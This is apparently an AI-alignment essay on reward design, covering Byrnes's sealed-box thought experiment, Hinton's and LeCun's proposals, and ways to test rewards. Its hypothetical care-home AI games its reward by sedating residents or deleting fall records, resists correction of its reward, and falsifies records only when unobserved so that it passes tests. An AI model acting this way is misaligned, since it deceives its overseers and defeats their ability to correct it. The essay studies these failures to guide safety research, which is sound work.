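In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks people in such a box would invent new sciences and industries, as they have on Earth, but today's models could not. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. They could instead keep the ideas that helped them achieve their goals, but over the centuries, success would then shape them more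 and human writing less, until human writing had little influence left.

A commenter replied that people also keep the ideas that work, but their social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had picked up something like those instincts through imitation might use them to guide its later learning. Nobody knows whether the instincts would survive that learning. Human instincts have an advantage because every child inherits them afresh, whatever the parents have learned. Engineers could try to reproduce this by regularly retraining the models on the original human text.

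Language models may have come closer to making progress on their own since Byrnes described the box in February 2026. But people still choose many of the models' problems and check much of their work, so the models are not sealed in.

### Maternal instincts and guardrails

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI maternal instincts. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Hinton doubts that people could keep such an agent submissive, because it would be much smarter than they are and would find ways around their restrictions. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

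Hinton also thinks most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is plausible, since an agent judges a change to itself by the goals it has now, and a loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child. But an AI with a bad goal would protect it for the same reason. The care-home AI would have a reason to stop anyone correcting its reward, because the correction would lead to more recorded falls. Developers would therefore have to get the maternal instinct right before the AI could resist changes.

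The comparison with mothers has other weaknesses. A baby's crying controls its mother to some extent, but she decides when a two-year-old goes to bed and what it may put in its mouth. People cared for by an AI mother might likewise be safe but have little say in their own lives. Mothers also tend to put their own children ahead of other people's, so a programmer would have to decide which people the AI should treat as its children.

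LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* summarises his reply. LeCun would hardwire an AI to act only to achieve the objectives people gave it, within guardrails that include empathy and subservience to humans. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compares these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

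The simple rules seem fairly practical, because engineers can build a detector for people near a knife, and a robot that breaks the rule will usually do so visibly. Subservience and empathy are much harder to write. A machine can also appear to have both while it is weak, just as an employee may obey a boss only until a better job comes along. Hinton's doubts about submission apply to LeCun's first guardrail.

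LeCun also observes that parental instincts extend to other species, so people nurture helpless or cute animals they might otherwise eat. This offers some hope that a machine could care about creatures unlike itself. But it suggests that the inborn detectors behind parental care are crude, since a puppy can trigger them. A powerful machine with an equally crude detector might find something that triggers it more strongly than people do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* mentions the possibility of an AI replacing people with happy-looking puppets.

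Marblestone thinks Hinton's "wacky-sounding" idea could become a real research programme that compares the steering circuits of different species. But he warns in *Asterisk* that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered "might not generalize" to an artificial superintelligence. This warning is worth taking seriously because human social drives evolved among people of roughly similar strength who could punish or abandon one another. Nobody has seen how those drives would work in a mind that could copy itself, rewrite its own reward function and ignore everyone else's anger.

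### Whether short rewards would make safe goals easy to write

If Byrnes is right that a few hundred lines of code could produce human compassion, a safe reward function might not take long to write. The human brain is some evidence that such code is possible, because its inborn rewards make most people at least somewhat compassionate.

However, dangerous rewards are short too, such as the care-home reward, which takes one line. Its programmer could add a penalty for sedating residents and another for changing the records, but only after thinking of both plans and finding a way to detect them. An AI that considers more plans than the programmer did may still find one that the penalties miss.

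MIRI's essay also claims that intelligence has a relatively simple core, which many kinds of training could find, while good goals have no such core. Byrnes is less pessimistic, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how narrow a target good goals are. Human variation gives him some support. People differ widely in how much sympathy or guilt they feel, yet hardly any of them want to kill everyone, so an engineer might not have to set every drive exactly right. This evidence is limited, though, because hardly anyone has had the power to kill everyone.

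### Where research would help most

If reward functions are short but nobody knows what to put in them, reward design deserves much more attention. It takes fairly few resources, because researchers can propose rewards, look for flaws in them and try them on small agents. Byrnes wants a field devoted to it. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that research on language models has the same gap, because most researchers study the results of the few existing training methods instead of trying different rewards and comparing them.

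If the brain's rewards are too numerous or too strange to guess, studying the hypothalamus and brainstem looks more promising. Researchers could look for the circuits behind sympathy and parenting and copy whatever principles they find. But the same work might also uncover the drives needed for competence, which could bring brain-like AGI closer before anyone had worked out how to make it kind.

If innate knowledge is the hard part, or engineers can borrow a system's values from human data, it becomes more important to oversee what the system has learned. Everyday mistakes in knowledge will mostly show up by themselves, so researchers could concentrate on beliefs that matter only in rare emergencies, and on finding where a network represents concepts such as honesty and how those concepts affect its choices. Some of this work would also help with reward design, since a reward for honesty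 has to be connected to the right concept.

These choices also depend on what kind of AI people build. Marblestone concedes that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. Oversight of learned knowledge would be useful either way.

### Testing a reward before the system is powerful

Engineers can test a reward function before training any agent on it. For the care home, they could build a simulation, have a search program look for the highest-scoring plans, and show those plans to people. If the simulation included doctors and drugs, mass sedation would rank near the top. But if nobody had thought to let the simulated AI edit the records, the search would miss the highest-scoring plan, which is to edit them.

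They could also train agents of increasing ability and compare actual falls with recorded ones. In the example, the difference is zero for every plan until an agent learns to delete records, and then the difference jumps to 40. Engineers could not predict this jump from the earlier zeros. The comparison also can't detect mass sedation, because actual and recorded falls both drop to 5. To detect it, someone would have to measure the residents' wellbeing in other ways.

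Engineers could expose the problem earlier by giving a weak agent abilities it would not otherwise have yet, such as a button that deletes records. If it pressed the button, they would learn about the flaw while it was still easy to fix. In its essay, MIRI accepts that such experiments can help, but only if researchers foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still work in a much more capable system. MIRI doubts that anyone could do all of this. Some situations are especially hard to stage, such as one in which an AI correctly concludes that it could overpower its developers.

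Repeating a test many times gives less assurance than it seems to. If an AI passes n independent tests without a failure, the most that statistics can say with 95% confidence is that

failure rate < about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million decisions. The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real use. An AI that falsifies records only when it is sure nobody can check might pass all 3,000 tests, then falsify records the first time it is sure of that.

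A more direct test would examine the AI's learned value function. Engineers could describe a plan the AI had never tried, such as deleting the records, and measure the value the function assigned to the expected result. They would have to think of the plan themselves, and they would need to know that they were reading the right part of the network and that the AI had understood the plan.
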